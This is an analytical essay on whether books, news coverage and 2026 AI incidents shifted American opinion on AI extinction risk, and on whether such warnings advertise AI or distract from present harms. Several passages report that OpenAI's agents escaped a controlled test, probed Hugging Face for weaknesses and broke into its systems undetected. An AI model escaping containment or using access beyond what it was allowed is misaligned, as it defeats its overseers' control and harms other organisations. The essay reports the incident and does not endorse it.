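All of these researchers tested warnings. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which people read *AI Snake Oil*, *The AI Con* or even a sceptical article about AI, and then said how dangerous or overhyped they thought AI was. The closest example is the 40 people who read the AI Impacts counterarguments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, included headlines about AI's benefits in experiments with 10,800 people, but those headlines praised AI rather than arguing that it was overhyped.

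Good news about AI can change what people want governments to do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans information that presented AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive version made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI-based technology. *AI Snake Oil* might instead make readers think extinction is less likely and regulation more attractive.

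Research on climate change gives a better idea of what sceptical texts can do. According to GW Today's *Study*, the political scientists Ethan Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Wood found that articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate, but only briefly. The gains almost disappeared when people read articles that cast doubt on the science. If opinions about AI change in the same way, a person who reads Yudkowsky and Soares in September and Bender and Hanna in October could end up roughly where they started. A survey in November would then show no effect from either book, although both had persuaded the reader for a while.

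The comparison with climate change has limits, because that issue has divided American voters for decades and most people have heard both sides many times. Fewer people have a settled opinion about superintelligence, so a first warning or debunking might shift opinion further.

Climate researchers have also tested people who doubt the danger, a group the Harvard event was unlikely to attract. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 climate sceptics read a randomly chosen article, either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles moved their overall attitudes by 0.072 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. If estimates of the chance of extinction from AI had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a shift of that size would be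 about 2 points.

The climate sceptics changed their views more on how urgent the problem was, by 0.23 standard deviations. Their views on policy, plans to act and donations barely contributed to the overall effect. The Doomsday readers' answers likewise showed a clear change on AI's effect on society but none on who was to blame for its mistakes. A single article seems able to change opinions about its main subject without much effect on the other views and actions a campaigner might hope to change.

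### How long a change lasts

The Harvard audience, the Doomsday readers and the participants in both older tests all gave their first and second answers on the same occasion. The Existential Risk Observatory says that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research, but it did not check whether the effects it found lasted. No published study appears to have resurveyed people weeks after they read about existential risk from AI.

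The best evidence on how long persuasive writing affects opinion comes from newspaper opinion pieces on other subjects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five such pieces or none, and questioned them again later. Readers moved towards the writer's view by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and a detectable effect remained after a month. Their views on subjects the piece had not discussed hardly changed.

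The researchers wrote in The Washington Post that a piece about veterans had raised agreement with its argument by 28 percentage points right after reading, and that 14 points of that gain remained a month later. All five pieces lost about half their effect in 30 days. If the Harvard result were entirely real and faded at the same rate, the audience's average estimate would have been about 3 points above its starting level by mid-April.

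A book takes many hours to read, which might make its effect last longer. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last*, using Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 464-page bestseller about where food comes from. In 2007 the University of Pennsylvania sent the book to all its new students and asked them to read it before they arrived. That autumn the researchers surveyed a large psychology class and compared the 320 first-year students with 274 older students, hardly any of whom had read it. A year later they surveyed the next class, which included 172 second-year students who had received the book in their first year. Students answered all questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

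| | Book group, 2007 | Others, 2007 | Book group, 2008 | Others, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven attitudes | 5.41 | 4.30 | 4.62 | 4.55 |
| American food is getting worse | 6.74 | 4.79 | 5.57 | 5.03 |
| Opposes subsidies for corn | 5.04 | 3.77 | 4.11 | 3.54 |
| Committed to the environmental movement | 4.96 | 4.09 | 5.36 | 5.63 |

Soon after reading, the book group scored more than a point higher on average. A year later the gap had almost disappeared. The groups still differed clearly on only two of the seven attitudes, those on food quality and corn subsidies, and those gaps had shrunk by more than half.

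In the last row, the book group was more committed to the environmental movement a year after reading than just after, but the other students' commitment rose much further over the same year. Without that comparison, Pollan's influence would seem to have grown. Researchers studying AI opinion could easily make the same mistake if they followed only readers through 2026, a year full of news about AI.

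Hormes and colleagues did not assign the book at random, and they surveyed different students each year. First-year students differ from older ones in other ways, and the university also held a lecture and discussion groups, so the book may not explain the whole effect. Only 54% of the first-year students had read all or most of it. These weaknesses make the size of the initial effect uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that it faded.

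The researchers suggest that the two surviving beliefs lasted because they were new to the students and required no change of habits. A student can keep opposing corn subsidies without changing what they eat. On this account, a belief that superintelligence could kill everyone has a fair chance of lasting, since few readers start with a firm opinion and they can hold the belief without changing their daily lives. Protesting, voting and talking to friends, which the book recommends, are more like giving up meat because they require people to act differently. This is speculation based on a study of one book about food, because nobody has published a similar study of a book about AI.

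Cost is one likely reason. Suppose researchers gave one random group *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and another a book about something else, then compared their average estimates of the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d points, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

readers, where s is the standard deviation of the estimates. If s is again 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 560 people per group. If half the effect fades within a month, the study has to detect 2.5 points, and that takes about 2,260 per group. Questioning everyone before they start would reduce these numbers, but people who gave up on the book or ignored the second survey would push them up again.

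### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who want the public to act on AI should mostly stop talking about extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both want stronger safeguards on AI, and for the campaign agency Blue State. They give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that may backfire. In their view, reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover to relate the warning to.

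An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

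Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their method can't show that, because it only ranks messages against each other. A message about extinction could persuade 25% of people to sign a petition and still rank below one about jobs that persuaded 30%. They also didn't measure whether anyone changed their beliefs or signed anything. Their focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

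Each theme had three messages, so one badly written message could also drag down the theme's average. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a single message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real.

The best message also depends on what the sender wants. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on language, published *Framing the Social Implications of AI* in May 2026. It recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public, instead of telling stories about inevitable harm. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* reports that the advice is based on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 American adults, a far larger sample than in any of the AI studies above except Hoes and Gilardi's. But the institute aimed to build support for fairer technology,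 so it might have counted a message that made people fear for human survival as a failure.

The research firm Engagious studied how to make an AI catastrophe believable. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences work. The summary reads like advice to a campaign for AI regulation, but Engagious does not say who commissioned or paid for the research, or how many people took part.

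In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Appealing to authority also worked poorly for AI Impacts, where the argument from expert opinion did worst of eleven at raising people's estimates. That argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, and a reader suggested that people who had started with higher estimates moved towards the experts' number. Engagious gives no such figure, so conservatives may have had a different objection, such as distrust of executives who sell the product they warn about.

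Between the two rounds, more details emerged about a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both liberals and conservatives. The new script still began with present harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, before moving on to the break-in and future catastrophe. This order may reconcile the result with Trippenbach and colleagues' advice, because catastrophe may be a weak place to start but more believable after harms that people already recognise and a real example.

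The two rounds are only roughly comparable, however, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it applied to them. The August groups may also have differed from the July ones. A proper test would have shown both scripts to similar people in the same week.

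Belief in catastrophe may also matter less for policy than campaigners assume. In July, participants supported all six proposals Engagious tested, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these specific measures much better than "more regulation" in general. The firm also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, but participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. By August, the break-in had been in the news for some weeks, but most participants had not heard of it before their session, and many were horrified.

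## News coverage, the AI incidents of 2026 and the polls that followed

A few weeks after those focus groups, from 17 to 20 September, Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults for Reuters. In the poll, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be about 90 million adults, far more than any book about AI has reached directly.

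September 2026 should therefore be the easiest month in which to see whether news changed people's minds. But few pollsters had asked the same question shortly before, and where they had, the answers mostly changed very little.

### How news can change an opinion

News coverage can change what people think about without changing what they believe, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. A voter who has long suspected that AI could end badly may not think about it for months, until a week of headlines brings it to mind. The effect should be much larger when pollsters ask an open question or have people rank issues than when a closed question already names the danger.

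Journalists also frame a story by choosing which part to emphasise. One reporter might present the Hugging Face break-in as corporate carelessness, because OpenAI failed to contain its own test. Another might present it as an early sign of machines escaping human control, and a third as proof that AI agents are as capable as their makers say. All three accounts could be accurate, but the first gives readers a reason to want fines and inspections, and the second a reason to want a halt to AI development.

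People also fit the news into stories they already know. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he turned to the bigger danger, he brought up the 1984 film *The Terminator*.

Whom journalists quote matters most on subjects that readers can't judge for themselves. Hardly anyone can check a forecast about superintelligence, so people go by who is making it and what that person stands to gain. A researcher who quits over the danger is harder to suspect of salesmanship than a chief executive is.

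Many voters also trust what their own party's politicians say about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Donald Trump returned to office between the two surveys and made AI an economic priority, which may explain the reversal, though the survey can't confirm it. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%, so the national figure alone doesn't show the shift within each party.

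### From the break-in to the resignation

OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. More details were still coming out on 16 September, when The Express Tribune carried a report that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

By then the bigger story was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes his explanation on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

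Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that he and others at the company really did believe AI could kill everyone, and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

Politicians and chief executives then took up the argument. On 11 September a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about extinction. He said he was not, and that he was concerned about what would happen if America didn't "win AI". He later called the fear of extinction a hoax. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for deliberately slower progress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, each backed him publicly.

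| Date in 2026 | Event or poll result |
|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument: 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely |
| Summer | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into another company |
| August | Existential Risk Observatory: 34% name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives his estimate |
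| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 13–15 September | Public First for Politico: 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| 17–20 September | Ipsos for Reuters: 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society |
| 18 September | CBS News publishes its poll |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC: 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its poll: 73% are concerned about human survival |

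Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. The resignation also can't have raised the share of people who named AI unprompted, which had already reached 34% in August.

### How outlets told the story

Researchers use content analysis to measure how often journalists use each frame. They sample articles from a fixed list of outlets over a fixed period, define each frame precisely enough that two people can apply it separately, and check how often the two agree. For example, an article might count as using an extinction frame only if extinction appears in the headline or the first few paragraphs. Nobody appears to have published such a count for September 2026, so individual articles can show which frames journalists used but not how common each one was.

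According to SmarterArticles, The Guardian's UK technology editor, Robert Booth, asked on 9 September how seriously people should take the warnings. He drew on the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former defence secretary Des Browne, as well as sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. Three days later, Vox covered the public reaction under the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream".

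Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside. He said his worst case was two years away, or six months to a year away in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents.

The consumer-technology site Tom's Guide reported on 13 September, in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, that the week had left "millions of people worried about the future of human existence". Public First only began its interviews that day, so the claim was a guess. It was probably right about the number, since one per cent of American adults is 2.6 million people, but many of them were already worried before the week began.

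Outlets also emphasized different issues when they reported on the polls. Common Dreams, which had described the risk in Politico's poll as "fear", put the industry's "corruption" in the same headline and quoted a Democratic senator who wanted to "pump the brakes". Reuters opened its own report with the 73% who thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and mentioned extinction only in the background paragraphs. A regular reader of Common Dreams would have read about corporate power, and a reader of the Reuters report about weak safeguards. Since people choose their outlets, differences between these readers' opinions wouldn't show that the coverage had caused them.

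### The poll reported at 63%

In Public First's poll for Politico, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, a figure several outlets reported in mid-September. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave another answer or didn't answer.

The Express Tribune describes the question as asking about the risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity", while SmarterArticles describes it as asking about the risk that AI "will someday" do so. The 17% who answered "almost certain" would be saying that AI has the power to destroy humanity in the first version, and predicting that it will in the second. Someone can be almost certain that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

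In this poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". They differed more on what to do, as 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters thought AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause.

Two unrelated results were also 63%. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 63% of respondents said AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

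SmarterArticles claims that belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September. Its earlier figure comes from the same Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But a person who puts the chance at 20% could honestly say both that the risk is moderate and that the outcome is unlikely. If these figures and The Argument's 27% from June formed one series, belief would have halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September. Differences in wording and in who took part are a much more likely explanation.

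CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That question is closer to what MIRI fears than one that doesn't specify who would cause the destruction, although a model could harm people without coming close to killing everyone. The result is consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear humans misusing AI than fear autonomous agents, because CBS News asked whether people worried about one danger, while Quinnipiac made them choose between two.

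### Did September's news change minds?

Reuters and Quinnipiac both published an earlier answer to the same question, which makes their polls more useful here than Politico's. Between August and the poll of 17–20 September, the share who told Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%. Reuters called this the highest level on record, but the record began only in March. If the August poll was the same size, the margin of error on the change is

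1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

Opinion may have worsened by several points or not at all. Half of the respondents were unsure or didn't answer, which left many people who could have made up their minds if the news had convinced them.

Quinnipiac University found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life fell from 55% in March to 53% in September. That drop is no more reliable than Reuters' small rise. The question is also a poor test of whether people had become more afraid of extinction. A break-in at a software company has little effect on most people's daily lives, and someone who finds a chatbot useful can still be frightened by what Coxon said. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a better test, but its September release includes no earlier result for that question.

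Before September's news, many people already thought AI was moving too fast. In May, 71% told YouGov so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC found 64%, with 27% saying the pace was about right. The 7-point gap doesn't show that the resignation calmed people down, because the two organisations recruit people differently and may have offered different answer options. But the lower September figure does make a large rise in concern harder to believe.

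The clearest sign that opinion moved is YouGov's report, after its poll of 18–21 September, that concerns were "rising quickly". That headline could refer to a rise since the spring or since Coxon resigned. The news could also have changed many minds without moving the national figure, if Coxon alarmed Democrats while Trump reassured Republicans. Opposite shifts in the two parties hid an effect in this way in Rutgers University's survey. In AP-NORC's poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

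SmarterArticles argues that whatever people came to believe in September, they did nothing about it. Its main evidence is a February march of about 300 people in London, which PauseAI, one of the groups behind it, called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. It also cites a March Gallup survey of Americans' worries, but AI was not among the sixteen topics, so respondents could not say they worried about it. Both the march and the survey took place months before Coxon resigned, so neither can show how people responded to him.

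The argument may still have some merit, because feeling helpless can keep people from marching as well as from naming AI as a top issue. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Did the book move the polls?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025, almost exactly a year before these polls. If it had shifted national opinion much, the change should appear between surveys taken before and after that date.

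| Question | Before the book | After the book | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2 points |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 47%, June 2025 | 46%, April 2026 | −1 point |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 43%, June 2025 | 45%, April 2026 | +2 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 points |

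The three small changes could all be sampling error. Even the survey by Pew Research Center (2026), with 3,488 people, has a margin of error of 1.8 points on a single result, and the margin is wider for a change between two surveys.

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is real, but it was measured over a period that began five months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 41% in April 2025 and 47% in June, then stayed about the same until the following spring. If opinion on daily life followed a similar path, nearly all of Quinnipiac's rise happened before the book was published. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote mainly about human extinction, and much less about how chatbots affect people's work.

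YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% by March 2025, then rebounded to 43% by June. Concern rose 8 points between March 2025 and April 2026, and the book came out during that period. Comparing only those two polls could give the book credit for the whole rise, but six of the points came before publication. Gallup describes a similar pattern in attitudes to AI generally, which improved for two years and then worsened in 2026.

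These surveys could have missed a brief effect. The Yahoo News poll took place within weeks of the book's release, but there is no matching result from August 2025 to compare it with. If the book and its publicity had raised concern by 4 points in September 2025, and the effect had then halved every month, less than a tenth of a point would have remained when YouGov asked again at the start of April. There is no evidence that this happened, and the sales figures make a rise of that size unlikely.

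The polls also can't show whether the book influenced the people who made the news in 2026. If it helped persuade a researcher to resign or a politician to draft a bill, its effect would appear in public opinion a year later and look like an effect of the news. Asking those people what changed their minds would be a better test than polling the public.

### Separating books, news, incidents and personal use

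Within twelve months, many Americans could have read a review of the book, heard about the break-in, seen Coxon interviewed and started using a chatbot at work. A national poll result combines the effects of all four. To separate them, researchers need to control who encounters what, or find cases where exposure was random.

For books, a pollster could offer a free copy to a random half of a panel and interview everyone again a month later. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't avoids the selection effect, because chance decided who got it. Suppose that 30% of those offered the book read it, that nobody else does, and that the two halves end up 1.5 points apart. The effect on the people who read it is then

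1.5 ÷ 0.30 = 5 points.

This assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who don't read the book, which is doubtful because the title alone says that everyone will die. Sending an electronic copy under a plain label might reduce this problem, but offering the other half a book on an unrelated subject wouldn't solve it.

If a poll is already under way when a big story breaks, researchers can compare the people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. A poll that ran from 5 to 11 September 2026 would have included some people interviewed before Coxon resigned and others interviewed after Hubinger replied. Public First began its poll five days too late for this comparison. Researchers also need to correct for when people respond, because those who answer a survey on its first day may be keener, older or less busy than those who answer on its last.

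Almost everyone who hears about a break-in hears about it through the news, so the effect of an incident on public opinion is hard to separate from the effect of its coverage. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face long before the public heard about it, and opinion could respond only to the report. Researchers could test how much the framing matters by randomly assigning people to one of three articles: one that presents the facts as a story about a careless company, one that presents the same facts as a story about lost control, and one on an unrelated subject. Engagious came close to this with its account of the break-in, but it did not randomly assign people to different versions.

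The effect of using AI on people's opinions of it is especially easy to misread, because frequent users are less negative but people who dislike AI avoid it. Even among daily users, 48% told Rutgers University in August that they were worried about AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children. Researchers could measure the effect of use by giving a paid chatbot subscription to a random half of a group of non-users and asking both halves about extinction six months later.

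All of these studies need more people than most news polls include. For a yes-or-no question, the sample-size formula from the experiments on reading uses p × (1 − p) in place of s², where p is the share who agree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise like the one Reuters reported, two separate polls would each need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.234 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,100 people.

Interviewing the same people twice requires far fewer respondents because each person serves as their own comparison. The number needed is multiplied by 1 minus the correlation between their two answers. If answers were as stable as the ones Annenberg got about AI's impact on the country, which had a correlation of 0.64, about 1,500 people would be enough.

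The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice in 2026. A third round in October that repeated an earlier question on human extinction would have shown who changed their minds after September and whether they were the people who had followed the news. Offering a book or a chatbot subscription to randomly chosen participants could then have shown whether those also affected people's views.

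## Whether extinction warnings advertise AI or distract from present harms

Many people who call AI overhyped think that extinction warnings do harm even when they change few minds about extinction. They argue that the warnings advertise AI, because a product that could end the world must be powerful, and that they draw attention away from harms AI is causing now. Emily Bender, co-author of *The AI Con*, made both arguments to the BBC. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and saying that companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

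Either claim could be true without the other. Stories about extinction could reduce news coverage of wrongful arrests and still frighten customers away from AI. They could also help sell AI without drawing attention away from the victims of wrongful arrests.

### The argument that warnings advertise AI

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* includes the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing" and quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote about AI doomsaying in the Los Angeles Times in 2023. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

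Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives a fuller version. A professor of communication at Boston College, he argues that companies attracting so much capital need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it can surely deal with a few work emails. His argument has four steps:

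1. An AI system that could kill everyone would have to be extremely capable.
2. People who hear the warning therefore come to think that AI is more capable.
3. People who think AI is more capable are readier to use it, pay for it or invest in it.
4. So the warnings make money for AI companies.

None of these steps requires anyone to be lying. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Seymour does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Other critics suspect a motive. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI agents impress investors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asks why OpenAI left the human prompts and interventions out of an alarming story about GPT-4 in a safety document it didn't have to publish. It suggests that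 such stories may be better advertising than anything a company could buy.

A correct warning could also advertise AI just as well as a mistaken one. Seymour claims that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken, but the argument that they advertise AI doesn't depend on that.

### The argument that warnings distract

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", whatever tech executives believe. She finds it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

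In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that it now seems to believe the myth. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wishes journalists would ask why building a technology qualifies someone to forecast the end of humanity.

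Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had argued earlier in Scientific American that warnings about theoretical harms distract from present ones. Their *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* calls for research and policy that keep the focus on not using AI to hurt people. A House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

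The distraction claim can also be set out in steps:

1. The public, newspapers, legislatures and funders have limited attention, time and money for AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take up some of it.
3. What they take would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. So present harms get less than they would have.

Most of the dispute is about whether attention to extinction risk takes attention away from present harms. It may not, since voters who read about superintelligence might otherwise have spent that time on something unrelated to AI, such as football. An article about extinction may also lead its readers to one about deepfakes.

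### What warnings do to individual readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with volunteers from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of The New York Times.

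Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. A dash means the article gives no result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
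| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

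Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one. It did not reliably lower any rating of present harms, and in Study 1 it raised one of those ratings. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed the threshold after correction. Study 3 gives better evidence on the same question because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around its +0.11, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Even a simple average of the two studies gives a fall of only about 0.15 points.

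These experiments measured participants' answers right after they read a few headlines, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm as serious without having to choose among them. Still, national polling is consistent with the result. Ortutay and Sanders reported that, after a month of extinction warnings in September 2026, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

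The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individual readers from present harms. But Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such a result doesn't show what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

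### Newspapers, legislatures and budgets

Extinction warnings can take staff and hearing time away from present harms even if they don't make people worry less about those harms. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff working on present harms, and warnings persuade the government to have 20 people work on catastrophic risks. If the budget is fixed, 80 are left for present harms. If the government is alarmed enough to pay for 40 new staff and splits them evenly between the two, present harms gain 20 people. The public could be equally worried about present harms in both cases, so researchers can't use a survey experiment to tell which one happened.

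The best way to test whether extinction warnings distract the press from present harms would be to count articles about each kind of harm before and after a wave of warnings. The closest substitute is Google search data cited by Swoboda and colleagues, which show that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after extinction became a big story in 2023. This suggests that readers had not lost interest, but editors could still have given present harms less space.

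Policymakers also continued to address present harms. Between June and November 2023, soon after scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. His reasons included the burden on the state's AI companies and the dangers of smaller models, which the bill did not cover.

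Counting bills has limits, because introducing one takes little of a legislature's time and most never become law. The best example of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers related to extinction and one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That may explain the agenda, but ministers still spent most of those discussions on catastrophe.

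Two grants count against the claim that extinction warnings draw research money away from present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. Per year, the first group received nearly four times as much as under its 2021 Ford grant, and the second about 1.7 times as much. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so the discussions may have begun before the warnings. Nobody knows how much the groups would have received if the warnings had not been made.

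Regulators' time is even harder to measure. Researchers could compare agencies' work plans, staffing and enforcement cases before and after a wave of warnings, but no one seems to have done so. Some conflict between priorities is likely. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which someone worried about present harms might prioritize but someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless. Other measures address both concerns. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power over the future, whether the result is extinction or some other catastrophe.

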